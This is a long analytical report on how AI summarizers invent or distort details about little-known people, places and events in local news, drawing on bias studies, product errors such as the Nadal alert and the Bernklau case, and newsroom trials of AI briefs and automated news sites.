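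e′ = e + ε · sign(∂L/∂e)

Here e stands for the numbers, L measures how far the model's output is from the reference summary, and ε sets the size of the shift. The model was trained to produce the same reference summary from the shifted numbers, so a small change in the article, such as a different name, should have less effect on the model's summary.

These are the percentages of summaries with a wrong nationality in both studies:

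| Model and training | Measured by | Asian names | European | African | Americas | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, full training | Ladhak and colleagues | 27.1 | 13.1 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| BART, adapter | Ladhak and colleagues | 12.8 | 8.1 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| BART, last layer only | Ladhak and colleagues | 11.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| BART, full training | Gupta and colleagues | 13.4 | 7.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
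| BART, AdvSumm | Gupta and colleagues | 4.4 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Flan-T5, full training | Gupta and colleagues | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.8 |

The two studies got very different rates for ordinary BART, 12.9% and 5.6%, even though both versions were trained on the same BBC collection, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But in every row, Asian names have the highest rate and European names the second highest.

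AdvSumm cut BART's errors by about two thirds, but the overlap between BART's summaries and human-written ones, measured by ROUGE-1, fell from 43.5 to 40.0. Flan-T5, a Google model trained to follow instructions, scored the same 40.0 without AdvSumm and made fewer than half as many nationality errors. AdvSumm lowered Flan-T5's error rate only slightly, from 0.76% to 0.72%. AdvSumm also doesn't stop models from inventing other details. In a separate test on political news, a model trained with it added three wounded people when summarizing a report of a church shooting in Texas.

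Gupta and colleagues suspect that instruction training had already solved most of the problem. Today's chatbots have had much more of this training than Flan-T5 had. The method also needs a model with separate parts for reading and writing, which most chatbots lack. Gupta and colleagues left adapting the method to such chatbots for later work.

Police notices also differ from these biographies in that they usually omit nationality. If a summary of the Dunsett Falls crash called Minh Nguyen "a Vietnamese driver", it would be adding a detail that nothing in the notice contradicts. Both studies measured how often a model overrides a stated nationality. Filling in a missing one should be easier, but neither study tested that.

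### A tennis star in a lesser-known player's story

On January 3, 2025, some BBC Sport app users received an alert that included the words "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish and had not come out as gay. Apple Intelligence, the AI software on recent iPhones, wrote the alert when it condensed several BBC notifications into one. According to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*, the false claim appeared to relate to a story about Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian player, and what his openness had meant for the sport.

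The alert kept da Silva's nationality and profession but gave him the name of a much more famous player. The model may have relied on stored knowledge and used the more common name, as with "Chicago" in the invented example about Dunsett Falls, because "Nadal" must follow "tennis player" far more often than "Reis da Silva" does in training data.

But we can't tell from the alert alone whether the model used stored knowledge of Nadal. Another notification in the same batch might have mentioned him, and the model could have merged the two stories. This is hard to check because, as the BBC pointed out, each phone probably summarized a different combination of notifications. The notification about da Silva may also have left out his name, in which case the model would have added a name instead of replacing one.

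The feature also made mistakes that didn't involve swapping people. Earlier the same day, it said the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship, when he had only won his semi-final. In December 2024, it had falsely reported Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. A model that gets headlines wrong this often might put the wrong name in one by accident.

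heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* blames the small amount of text that Apple's model receives. It condenses notifications that are already short, and it can't open the articles behind them. These notifications aren't thin sources as defined here, because the summary is shorter still. But a headline gives few clues about who a person is, so stored knowledge may have more influence than it would with a full article.

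The BBC complained about the Mangione alert in December. Apple replied in January by promising to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries, which drew more criticism. It then disabled the summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3 and put those for other apps in italics, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Apple turned news summaries back on in a test version of iOS 26, where users can choose which types of app to include.

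The false statement in this case was unusual because it was about the famous person. The summary left out Da Silva, the story's actual subject. If a model made the same error with a local press release, it would be easy to spot, since an editor in Dunsett Falls would notice a tennis champion's name in the police log. The error would be harder to catch if the name were only regionally famous.

### A court reporter described as the criminal

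Martin Bernklau is a German journalist who covered trials in Tübingen for decades. In 2024 he entered his name and town in Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to find out how people had received his articles. Copilot falsely described him as a man who had confessed to abusing children, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on the bereaved. These were descriptions of defendants in cases he had covered, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*. Copilot also supplied his address and telephone number.

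Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, which the authorities rejected because no real person had written the statements. After a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared, then came back a few days later. By September 2024, Microsoft had given Copilot a fixed reply saying that Bernklau was not guilty of any of the accusations.

Those facts are well documented, but the explanation for them is a guess. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer, gives the usual one in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). He writes that Bernklau's articles "must presumably" have been in the training data, so the words most strongly associated with Bernklau's name were about crimes. If so, the model had stored his name with the crimes but not the fact that he had reported on them.

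Another possible explanation is that Copilot found Bernklau's articles online and mistook the author for the defendant. In a German television report transcribed by the video translation platform alugha, alugha's founder Bernd Korz noted that Copilot combines ChatGPT with results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In that case, the model would have misread text it was given, which could happen even if Bernklau's name had never appeared in its training data.

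German newspapers usually withhold defendants' full names, which makes either explanation more plausible. In a report about "a 54-year-old man", the byline may be the only full name on the page. Copilot called Bernklau a 54-year-old man in one answer and a 37-year-old in another, as if it had attached his name to several defendants. The address and phone number seem to have come from a web search, but that is little evidence of where the accusations came from.

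Nobody gave Copilot a document to summarize, so the case doesn't directly show what happens when a model summarizes a press release. It is still relevant because many local documents name people connected to a crime they didn't commit. A police notice may name the officer to call with information, and a court list may name the judge and the lawyers. These people's names can appear in hundreds of crime reports that contain almost no information about them. They resemble the county commissioner whose name a model recognizes without having any facts about the person.

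If Copilot simply misread his articles, the danger is wider, and could affect a police officer who had never been in the news before.

### What changes when only the person's gender changes

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, studied summaries about people who are almost certainly unknown to any model. He took social workers' care records for 617 older people in London and used Llama 3 to make a second version of each with the gender reversed. He checked that the two versions had the same number of sentences and matching word counts. Four models summarized all the texts under six different length limits, producing 29,616 summaries.

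Llama 3's summaries of men and women did not differ significantly in tone, topics or word choice. BART and T5, the two oldest models, showed some differences. The largest differences came from Google's Gemma, which, like Llama 3, dates from 2024. It used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men, though the records were identical except for gender. "Complex" appeared 167 times in summaries about men and 105 times in those about women, often in the phrase "complex medical history".

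In one pair of summaries, Gemma's output described an 84-year-old man as living alone with a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package, but described a woman with the same record as "independent" despite her limitations. In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to these as "health complications".

Rickman then checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for the men or omitted them for the women. He searched all the models' summaries for any of 54 medical terms that didn't appear in the original text. Out of about 1.6 million chances to add such a term, he found 18 cases, 11 of them about women. So the differences came mostly from what Gemma left out and how it worded the rest. He didn't search for other kinds of invention, such as a false statement about how someone manages at home.

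The summary with "health complications" is faithful by the definition used here, because the record supports it. It could still do harm, since a care manager who reads only the summary might decide that the woman needs less help. A check for unsupported statements would miss this.

Some differences went beyond softening a fact. BART wrote that one woman "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but left this out for a man with an otherwise identical record. The statement presumably had some basis in the record, since BART took the word "unwise" from such records for both sexes. It used the word 12 times for women and five times for men, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

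Rickman's records were at most 500 words long, and both newer models were small. He also cites research on Wikipedia articles that found more gender bias in Llama 3, so its good result with these records may not hold for other kinds of text.

### A test on Apple's newer model

*On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, tested a more recent model, the one that runs Apple Intelligence on people's devices. The researchers wrote more than 70,000 short scenarios about people at work in which a pronoun could refer to more than one person. In "The doctor called the nurse because she was running late", for example, either person could be late. Apple's model chose one person in 77% of its summaries, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes, compared with about half if it had chosen at random.

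Each such choice adds a detail, because the source doesn't support one reading over the other. In 900 other ambiguous scenarios about social groups, the model invented a connection between a person and a statement 15% of the time, and 72% of those connections followed stereotypes. Gemma3-1B, a Google model about a third of the size, invented connections 6% of the time, so size alone doesn't explain the problem.

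The researchers also had the model summarize 200 generated news stories that stated the main person's ethnicity. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* reports that the summaries mentioned ethnicity for 53% of White people, 64% of Black people, 86% of Hispanic people and 89% of Asian people. These summaries were faithful, like most of Gemma's, but a reader who saw enough of them might think that Asian people were in the news because of their ethnicity.

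AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial gender biases* objects that the researchers made their messages ambiguous on purpose and ran them through Apple's developer tools. That's a fair criticism of the rates, since most real notifications aren't written to be ambiguous, but it doesn't explain why the choices leaned towards stereotypes. Police notices can also be ambiguous by accident. If the Dunsett Falls notice read "Ostrell and her passenger, a nurse, spoke to an officer before she left", a summary would either keep the ambiguity or pick a reading without evidence.

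### Which effects are likely in current models

The evidence is strongest for names and gender, because the researchers changed the name or gender and kept the rest of the text the same. Ladhak and colleagues can therefore attribute the false nationalities to the names, and Rickman can attribute the missing illnesses to gender. In the Nadal and Bernklau cases, outsiders saw only what the products wrote, so either error could have come from stored knowledge or from poor reading. One example of each also doesn't show how often such errors happen.

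Only the effect of social groups has been tested on a model in use in 2026, a small one built to run on a phone. Gupta and colleagues published their results in 2025, but BART dates from 2019 and Flan-T5 from 2022. None of these studies included a large flagship model. The newest models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment almost always followed a sentence that contradicted what they had stored, so they would probably leave Tsukahara in France. This result is less reassuring about details a document omits, because the model then has no sentence to follow.

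Both product errors would be fairly easy to reproduce in experiments. To test the Bernklau explanation, a researcher could give a model court reports with the defendants' names removed, vary the byline between a veteran court reporter and an invented name, and count the summaries that accuse the author. If the summaries accused the invented author just as often, poor reading would be enough to explain the errors. For the Nadal alert, the researcher could have a model summarize headlines about little-known athletes one at a time, so that no second story could supply a famous name. Any famous name in a summary would then have to come from the model's training.

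The same method would work for places, though none of these researchers tested them. A researcher could write a report of a fire in Paris, Texas, that names the state only once, at the top, and count how many summaries place the fire in France. Repeating the test with Dunsett Falls would show how often a model puts a town it has never encountered in the wrong state.

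## What local newsrooms found when they tested AI summaries

Council meetings are a useful place to start because their transcripts contain many facts about people a model has probably stored little information about, such as residents complaining about parking. If obscurity were enough to cause fabrication, summaries of these meetings should contain many fabricated details.

Several newsrooms have tried AI on meetings, and a few on advisories and police records. Many were judging tools they had built or paid for, and none compared the tools' results for famous people with those for unknown people.

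### Four chatbots and three local governments

Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, led the most systematic of these tests and described it in *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). Her team gave ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity Pro the transcripts and minutes of local government meetings in Clayton County, Georgia; Cleveland; and Long Beach, New York.

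Three prompts asked for a short summary of about 200 words, and three asked for a long one of about 500. The simplest short prompt was "Give me a short summary of this document." Another specified 200 words and plain language, and the third listed six questions, such as who spoke and which items the council approved or denied. The team ran every prompt five times because chatbots rarely give the same answer twice. They compared the resulting 120 summaries per meeting with summaries they had written themselves.

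The short summaries by every chatbot except Gemini beat the human ones, with more facts and almost no hallucinations. The chatbots' long summaries contained only about half the facts in the human versions, and more hallucinations than the short ones. People took three to four hours to write each summary, and the chatbots took about a minute.

The short and long summaries covered meetings with the same people, so those people's obscurity can't explain why the long summaries were worse. But a longer summary also has more statements that could be wrong, and CJR gives no separate error rates for the two lengths. The sources weren't thin either, since a person would have found twice as many facts to include as a chatbot did. The test therefore offers some support for the idea that long summaries are risky, but it provides no evidence about thin sources.

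The simplest short prompt produced the most accurate summaries. Schellmann suggests that the other prompts' more specific demands and word limits may have reduced accuracy. That would fit the third view. A model asked which items the council denied may name some even if the council denied nothing, but a model asked for "a short summary" can leave out denials altogether.

ChatGPT-4o did best overall, and the share of facts it invented or got wrong stayed below 1%. But if summaries were as dense with facts as the Dunsett Falls notice, and each fact had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 26% of the short summaries and 53% of the long ones would contain at least one mistake. Schellmann recommends that people check even the short summaries and that newsrooms not publish the long ones.

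The most useful result for the dispute about obscurity is that the short summaries contained almost no fabrications. Most of the people at a Clayton County meeting are about as well known as Marta Ostrell. But three local governments is a small sample, and the team both wrote the human summaries and judged the comparison. The models are also old, as OpenAI had released ChatGPT-4o's successor by the time the article came out.

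### Meeting reports that readers see

Coastside News, which publishes two weekly papers south of San Francisco, prints AI reports of local meetings. The reports come from the startup Locunity and appear in a section named "Coastie", labeled as written by AI. Coastside's chief executive, Rich Klein, told Ulrike Langer, who writes the newsletter *News Machines*, that one of several dozen reports had contained a substantive error, involving a math problem and a misidentified speaker.

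That excellent-sounding figure is hard to reconcile with Langer's report that Locunity's drafts attribute a quote to the wrong person "roughly one in ten times". If this means one quote in ten, and each draft has five quotes, then 41% of drafts, or about 15 out of 36, would contain at least one misattribution. If it means one draft in ten, about four out of 36 would.

Either way, editors must have caught nearly all of these errors, or some went into print without anyone noticing. An editor checks names, quotes and numbers before a Locunity report goes out, but Klein described his own paper's editing as mostly checking the spelling of proper names, with corrections from readers who had been at the meeting. A spelling check won't catch a quote credited to the wrong councillor, and some meetings may have no readers present. Klein also has a financial interest in the answer, since he and another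 Coastside director have personally invested in Locunity. Coastside discloses this to its readers.

In 2024, Tom Cochran and David Mortlock launched Civic Sunlight, a Maine service that uses AI to turn recordings of council meetings into free newsletters, with no human writing. According to CJR's *The Rise of AI Local News* (2025), the service's newsletter for Concord, New Hampshire, wrongly reported that the council had approved funding for a sports field and a library activity center. The council had only discussed the field, and the city had funded the activity center years before.

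In both summaries, the software misread a full source and reported something people had only discussed as a decision. Stored knowledge may have contributed, because councils approve most of what they vote on and a model would be likely to predict an approval. It's just as likely that the software failed to process a long discussion correctly.

Cochran puts Civic Sunlight's accuracy at 90% to 95%, but nobody has explained how he arrived at that figure, so it can't be compared directly with the results of Schellmann's test. If it is the share of individual statements that are correct, a newsletter with 20 statements would contain one or two errors, far more than ChatGPT-4o made in that test.

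After these mistakes, Civic Sunlight began working with the *Midcoast Villager*, a Maine newspaper whose reporters use the summaries to decide which meetings to look into. Minnesota's MPR News uses a tool called LocalLens in the same way to follow 250 local governments. An editor there saw in a LocalLens report that a school district was considering whether to stop paying for employees' Ozempic, and sent a reporter the tip with a link to the recording. Pierce tells this story in *Building audience trust*, an article that was sponsored by the company that owns LocalLens and gives no error rates. Hearst, which owns the *San Francisco Chronicle* and the *Houston Chronicle*, has built a similar tool for its own reporters, according to INMA's *Hearst's new tool harnesses AI to expand local news coverage*.

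A false statement does less harm in a tip, because the reporter can check the recording before writing anything. Omissions matter more, because if these tools leave out half of what a person would have noted, as the chatbots did in Schellmann's long summaries, no reporter will find out about that half.

### Names the software mishears

Obscurity does cause one kind of error in these projects, but it happens before the summarizing starts. Many of the tools work from recordings, so software first has to turn speech into text. Civic Sunlight's AI transcribed Megunticook Lake as "Megunticock Lake", and the error reached subscribers. Misspelled names are the most common error in Locunity's drafts. Software can't tell from the sound whether a woman spells her name Christine or Kristine, and its training won't help unless she is famous.

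Nicholas De Leon, a *Consumer Reports* journalist who runs the Tucson Daily Brief in his spare time, has the same trouble with Spanish-language names. His software transcribes streamed meetings and drafts reports from the transcripts, and he checks each draft against the transcript before publishing. The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They're Trying to Build* (2026), by an AI journalist working under human editors, describes the process.

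Comparing a draft with the transcript catches the summarizer's errors but not errors in the transcript. If the software transcribes "Marta Ostrell" as "Marta Austral", a summary about Marta Austral is faithful to the transcript but still wrong. An editor needs to check the summary against another source, such as an agenda or a list of members.

The Sam Ellis Show describes a similar problem at Moj Kraj, a Croatian local news site. In November 2026 the site published an obituary of Miroslav Klarić, a film educator. Its software found a source that supported Friday as the day of his death, but missed another that gave Saturday. The publisher corrected the obituary after the Croatian Film Association contacted it. If Klarić had been a film star, the editor might have noticed the discrepancy in other obituaries, or readers might have pointed it out within minutes.

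To prevent misheard names, Locunity gives its system a list of speakers and some background on the agency before the meeting. Langer says this prevents most of the common errors. People who cover meetings also have trouble with names. City Bureau, a Chicago news organization, runs a network that pays residents, called Documenters, to take notes at public meetings in more than 20 cities. One Documenter complained that board members often don't say their names, so note-takers have to search a city website for the spelling during the meeting.

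In City Bureau's *Many Organizations Are Using AI Coverage* (2026), Eve Lacivita describes a briefing for Documenters to read beforehand. AI drafts it from earlier Documenters' notes, and editors who know the agency revise it. The briefing lists regular speakers and recent topics, and explains acronyms. Both organizations deal with obscurity by writing down the missing knowledge and giving it to the software or the note-taker, so that neither has to guess.

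### Newsworthy headlines

In *LLMs for Extracting Agenda Items from City Council Meetings*, a poster prepared with mentors from Carnegie Mellon University, Xia asks whether language models could make coverage of local public meetings more affordable and accessible. The project uses them to pick out agenda items and write newsworthy headlines.

A headline can be newsworthy but inaccurate. Suppose the Dunsett Falls council asked its staff for a report on library opening hours. An accurate headline would be "Council orders review of library hours", but nearly everyone in town would have a stronger opinion about the false headline "Council moves to close library". If a test ranked headlines by how strongly readers felt about them, a model that reported discussions as decisions, as Civic Sunlight's did in Concord, might well score higher because of its errors.

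### When the request goes beyond the source

The Lost Coast Outpost, a news site in Humboldt County, California, built a tool called LoCOBot that summarizes the agendas of public meetings. Its editor, Hank Sims, said in early 2023 that the site had had no problems with the tool's accuracy. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can AI programs be trusted to report the news?* attributes this mainly to the tool's use of simple commands to summarize a text. This is similar to Schellmann's result with the simplest prompt.

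LoCOBot can also retell an agenda as a bedtime story. In one story, Arcata's finance director, Tabatha, became "a hardworking and dedicated employee". That may be true, but LoCOBot had no information about her work. A fairy tale needs a heroine with a personality, and the agenda didn't describe one, so the model supplied it. Nobody would mistake the story for reporting, but it shows a model adding a detail about an obscure person because of what the user requested.

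Bay City News, a news agency in the San Francisco Bay Area, met the same problem with much higher stakes. From August to October 2025, its overnight editor, Gabe Agcaoli, used Google's Gemini to turn calendar entries and media advisories into short briefs. The agency had already verified the calendar entries, and it published none of the briefs. These are the ones for which Agcaoli gives a date:

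| Subject of the brief | Date | What Agcaoli found |
|---|---|---|
| Court hearing for San Mateo County Sheriff Christina Corpus | Aug. 22 | An invented backstory about confidential records, inmate deaths and a grand jury |
| Protest over immigration enforcement | Aug. 26 | Promotional language from a religious group and the immigration agency |
| Debt on taxi medallions | Aug. 27 | Medallions described as "now-worthless", which he changed to "devalued" |
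| Road and ground movement | Sept. 3 | A scientific explanation of buckling pavement that took about ten minutes to verify |
| Willie Mays | Sept. 22 | The first draft that was accurate throughout |
| Golden State Warriors | Oct. 17 | Mostly accurate |

The advisory about Corpus announced a procedural hearing and little else. Another editor spent more than eight minutes removing the false allegations, which could have exposed the agency to a libel claim. The promotional language came from the advisories, so the brief was faithful to them but not neutral. The pavement explanation may have been correct, but somebody had to spend ten minutes checking it.

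The Willie Mays entry is more worrying than it looks, because if that was the first fully accurate draft, every draft in the preceding weeks had needed at least one correction.

### Why Gemini added so much

Gemini was following instructions when it added details. Agcaoli had asked it to search the internet for extra context, explain why each event was significant and include background about the people and organizations involved. The limit was 250 words, so Gemini could have stopped at 60, but it could not have explained the significance of a procedural hearing without going beyond the advisory.

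The prompt also included 100 briefs by the agency's lead writers for Gemini to imitate. Those writers had presumably done some reporting, so their briefs would contain background missing from the calendar entries. The summarizers trained on BBC articles learned from such examples to include facts from outside the text, and Gemini may have learned to do the same.

It's unclear where the false backstory came from. Gemini could have found another sheriff's case online and confused it with this one, or it could have added details typical of stories about sheriffs in court. A model may also recognize a county sheriff's name but have little information about her, as with the county commissioner in the earlier example. All three explanations fit what Agcaoli logged.

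Gemini's best drafts were about a baseball legend and a famous basketball team, and its worst was about a county official, which could suggest that obscurity causes fabrication. But Gemini also did well with announcements of Clean Air Day and a mass casualty training exercise, neither of which is famous. Agcaoli himself sorted the results by type of story. He took less than five minutes to write and check briefs about sports and community events, about ten minutes for those about infrastructure or science, and at least ten for those about politics or court cases.

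All four flawed drafts in the table also come from the first two weeks, between August 22 and September 3, and both good ones came later. Agcaoli may have gotten better at using Gemini, or Google may have improved it. With only six dated examples, the type of story, the fame of the subject and the date could each explain the pattern.

### The cost of checking

Bay City News concluded that the AI briefs saved little or no time once they had been checked. "I did not feel like a writer. I felt like an auditor," Agcaoli wrote. He doesn't say how many briefs he produced or how long he would have taken to write one himself, so readers can't calculate how much time he saved or lost. For the sports and community items, which made up more than half of the total, five minutes may well have been an improvement.

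Part of the effort went into checking work that he hadn't done. Christoph Trattner, a professor at the University of Bergen, follows a Norwegian newsroom that uses AI on more than 200 stories a day and still has a person check every one. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) argues that the check is easy for whoever did the work. A reporter who sat through the Corpus hearing would have spotted the inmate deaths at once, while an editor who had only the advisory would have needed to look them up.

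Fame probably also affects how long checking takes. An editor in the Bay Area knows enough about the Warriors to notice most mistakes while reading, but nobody knows that much about a procedural hearing or a driver in Dunsett Falls. Agcaoli may have spent some of the extra minutes on legal stories because he could check so little from memory, and some errors in the sports briefs would have been easier to catch than the same errors elsewhere.

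Human checks can miss errors even in a well-staffed newsroom. *The Daily Beast*, a national political tabloid, tried using AI to write 150-word summaries of news stories. An error got through despite the safeguards, according to Arana (2026) in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*.

### Police blotters in Brainerd

The *Brainerd Dispatch* in Minnesota worked with the thinnest source, a police blotter, which lists incidents, often in only a line or two each. In 2023 the paper's managing editor, Renee Richardson, told The Christian Science Monitor that she hoped automating the blotter would save her reporters some time.

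The Associated Press and the University of Missouri built the system. According to AP's documentation, someone uploads a PDF from a police or other public safety agency, and a parser written for that agency's format pulls out the individual incidents and stores them in a database. The system lists the incidents in order of editorial priority, and a journalist picks the ones to publish. Software from the company Lede AI then combines the chosen incidents into one draft story per agency, which a journalist reviews.

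This design avoids most of the problems at Bay City News. Nobody asks the software to explain why an incident matters or to search for background on the people involved. Each story covers several incidents, so the software doesn't need to stretch one to article length. The crash outside the Dunsett Falls library would be one item among several, and nine facts are plenty for that.

Meir wrote in *Introducing 5 AI solutions for local news* that AP released the code for any newsroom to use. Neither her announcement nor AP's documentation includes figures on errors in the drafts or time saved at the paper. The parsers handled only three Minnesota agencies, and the developers listed support for other blotter formats as future work.

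### Comparing the meetings with the advisories

Together, the trials seem to favor the third view. Short summaries of long meetings contained almost no fabrications, but briefs based on short advisories contained serious ones, even though most of the subjects in both were little known.

But the source was only one of several differences. Schellmann's team asked for a summary of a document, while Agcaoli asked for a news brief with outside context. He used Gemini, and a Gemini model was the only chatbot in Schellmann's test that failed to beat the human summaries. Her team scored hundreds of summaries against a fixed list of criteria, while he recorded what he had to fix. A model also has more chances to invent something dangerous when the subject is a court case than when it is a discussion of sewer rates.

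The instruction to add context is the difference most likely to matter, and it would be easy to test. Bay City News still has its calendar entries and advisories, so an editor could run each one through Gemini twice, once with Agcaoli's prompt and once without the sentences about context and significance, and count the unsupported statements in both sets. If the invented backstories disappeared, the likely cause would be the gap between the request and the source rather than the sheriff's obscurity. If Gemini still added a grand jury to the Corpus summary when asked only to rewrite the advisory, that would be evidence against the third view.

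To learn whether fame makes a difference, the editor would have to compare stories of the same type, such as a procedural hearing for a celebrity and one for an unknown person. Bay Area courts hold both, and the advisories for them probably look much the same.

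## What went wrong in automated local news products

At Bay City News, an editor deleted the invented allegations about the sheriff before publication. Other companies have built local news sites where software both writes and publishes the stories, so similar errors reach the public. Journalists and local officials have documented enough of these errors to examine how each one happened.

Before an automated local news product writes a summary, it has to find a source, such as a police department's Facebook post or another outlet's article, and then establish when the event took place and which people and places the source means. If any of these steps goes wrong, the story will be false even if the summary is faithful to the text the model received. Suppose the software found the Dunsett Falls notice two years late and published "A pickup truck hit a parked car outside the library on Tuesday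 evening." The notice supports every word, but readers would think the crash had just happened.

### Old news in Gallup

Prism News, a startup in Tel Aviv with four employees, ran more than 200 AI-written sites in the United States. Some covered hobbies such as bonsai, and others covered counties, including McKinley County, New Mexico, where the daily *Gallup Independent* had closed in February 2026 after more than a century.

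In late July, monsoon rains flooded Gallup, and Prism published a story about a woman who drowned in floods. Residents thought she had just died, but city officials told Lohmann (2026), in *As Gallup officials respond to recent flooding*, that she had died the year before and that the new floods had killed nobody.

A Prism story of July 18 reported that someone had robbed and beaten two women at the local Walmart. Further down, the article dated the robbery to March 3, 2020. The story still got about 250 shares and dozens of comments, most of them complaining about security at the store. The police chief didn't know where Prism had found the story.

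Prism also got the date of a council decision wrong. It reported that the council voted on April 29 to postpone action on a proposed data center. The *Gallup Sun*, the weekly paper that broke the story, dated the vote April 28, according to Straight Arrow News' *When AI reports the news, facts don't always get in the way*.

Nobody has published the texts Prism's software used. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a digital media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, told Lohmann that the McKinley County site seemed to rely largely on Facebook posts, whereas Prism's other sites mostly recycled news reports. If the software copied an old post about a drowning without its timestamp, the text would have looked current during another flood.

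The robbery is harder to explain that way, because the article contained the right date. The model seems to have reported its source correctly. The mistake was choosing a six-year-old crime as news, and a simple rule comparing the event date with the publication date would have prevented it. The council error may have come from mistaking an article's date for the date of the vote, but that is a guess.

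Prism didn't reply to either outlet. It published a story headlined "Gallup officials warn AI news is spreading flood misinformation", which cited Lohmann's reporting but left out that Lohmann had named Prism as the outlet in question.

### Does sparse coverage explain the old stories?

Zachary Metzger, who directs Northwestern University's State of Local News Project, told Straight Arrow News that such errors are predictable where AI has little local news to draw on. He said AI will end up "pulling things from a year ago or several years ago" without detecting how old they are.

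The first half of this explanation applies the third view to a whole website. Suppose a town produces two new stories a day and a local site's publisher wants to run five. The other three have to be old, repetitive or invented, like the padding in a long article about the Dunsett Falls crash. Prism's site for Grand Traverse County, Michigan, published two to six local stories a day. Nobody has reported how many the Gallup site published, or whether the software had a quota.

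The second half is right about an undated text on an obscure event. A model given an undated report of Hurricane Katrina flooding New Orleans could supply the year from stored knowledge, but it couldn't do that for a drowning in Gallup. Obscurity therefore makes an event harder to date, even if it doesn't affect how well the model summarizes. This doesn't explain the robbery, where the date was available.

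Gallup also had more news than Metzger's explanation might suggest. Mahadevan considered it a news desert, but Metzger doesn't, because it still has the weekly *Sun*. The area also has two public radio stations. In the week of the drowning story, the city was dealing with historic floods and a massive water main break.

Prism used outdated material elsewhere too, even when newer material existed. Allan Leibowitz runs digitalDrummer, a site that measures latency, the delay between hitting an electronic drum and hearing it. Prism rewrote one of his articles and ranked the fastest and slowest drum modules using an old version of his results table. Leibowitz told Spin Class for its article *The Tiny Israeli Start-Up Behind Hundreds of AI Pink Slime News Sites* (2026) that the rankings were no longer accurate.

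The Gallup errors came mostly from retrieval and dating, and a better summarizer would not have fixed them. Given the same undated post about a drowning, even a perfectly faithful model would have written much the same story. Sparse coverage probably also makes old stories more likely to surface.

One way to test Metzger's explanation would be to compare how often Prism reported old events as new in counties with one news outlet and in counties with several. That would now be difficult because Prism's sites went down on August 13, 2026, according to Spin Class' *I Try to Assume Stupidity Instead of Malice* (2026). A message later announced that the company had completed its "initial experiment". Howard's *Prism News shuts down network of more than 200 AI-generated local news sites* (2026) reported that Prism's Facebook pages no longer link to the articles.

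### Errors where there was plenty to copy

In northern Michigan, Prism could rewrite the work of several established newsrooms. Interlochen Public Radio's *Michigan's newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others' reporting* (2026) lists no cases there of old stories presented as new, which fits Metzger's explanation, but it does list other errors. One article put Traverse City in southwest Michigan instead of the northwest. Another gave the wrong figure for what the state spends on sending children elsewhere for mental health care, and a third gave the wrong reason for a recall petition against the county's prosecuting attorney.

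These errors look like failures in the writing. The wrong figure and the wrong reason could be misreadings, though nobody has published them alongside the original reports. The location was more likely added, since a local reporter has little reason to tell local readers where Traverse City is.

Prism stated on its website that "individual articles are not hand-edited before publication", though automated checks ran first. It corrected several stories after Interlochen Public Radio pointed out errors. Daniel Koren, Prism's head of growth partnerships, told Spin Class that the system collects facts from several independent sources and writes a new article, often with more context and a different angle. Gemini had similar instructions at Bay City News, and the context it added included a mention of a grand jury.

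Prism's most serious addition to a story was a teenager's real name. Interlochen Public Radio had interviewed a parent whose child was attacked in a residential facility, and had withheld the child's name. Maxwell Howard, the station's reporter, guesses that the software identified the child from public records. Prism removed the name after the station complained, but didn't explain how it got there. Koren wrote that "we occasionally make mistakes" and correct them, and that each fix can permanently improve the system.

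The added name was true, and unlike Juncker's first name, it did harm because it was true. A fact-checker looking only for false statements would have approved it.

A written summary can leave out what people looked like, but a picture of them can't. Some of Prism's AI-generated images gave people the wrong race, and one showed sheriff's deputies rescuing a group in a life raft during a flood, which never happened. The chicken farmer Jonah Ezell said an image of him "almost passes," but it included structures he doesn't have.

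### Invented officials in north London

The clearest failures in the writing come from North London News, a website that appeared in late 2025. Tobitt's *London news website publishes misleading 'AI-generated fiction'* reports that the site seems to have rewritten stories from the *Barnet Post*, MyLondon and other real outlets. One article, about a housing plan in East Finchley, cited the East Finchley Residents' Association and its chair, Sarah Johnson, but neither seems to exist.

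Another article, about Barnet Council rejecting a plan for 1,485 homes, credited its information to the journalists "Jane Doe of Barnet Times", "John Smith of Finchley Press" and "Tom Harris of London Borough News". The *Finchley Press* has closed, and *London Borough News* never existed.

In the middle of the East Finchley story, the site accidentally published a paragraph of model output promising a comprehensive report "with detailed attributions and a neutral tone". This suggests that the prompt asked for detailed attributions, which require names. If the original article had only a few names, the model could either fall short of the request or invent more. "Jane Doe" and "John Smith" are standard placeholder names in English, so they are nearly direct evidence that the model was drawing on its prior.

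This supports the third view, except that the original stories were thin only relative to the kind of text the model had to write. They were ordinary news reports and may have contained plenty of facts.

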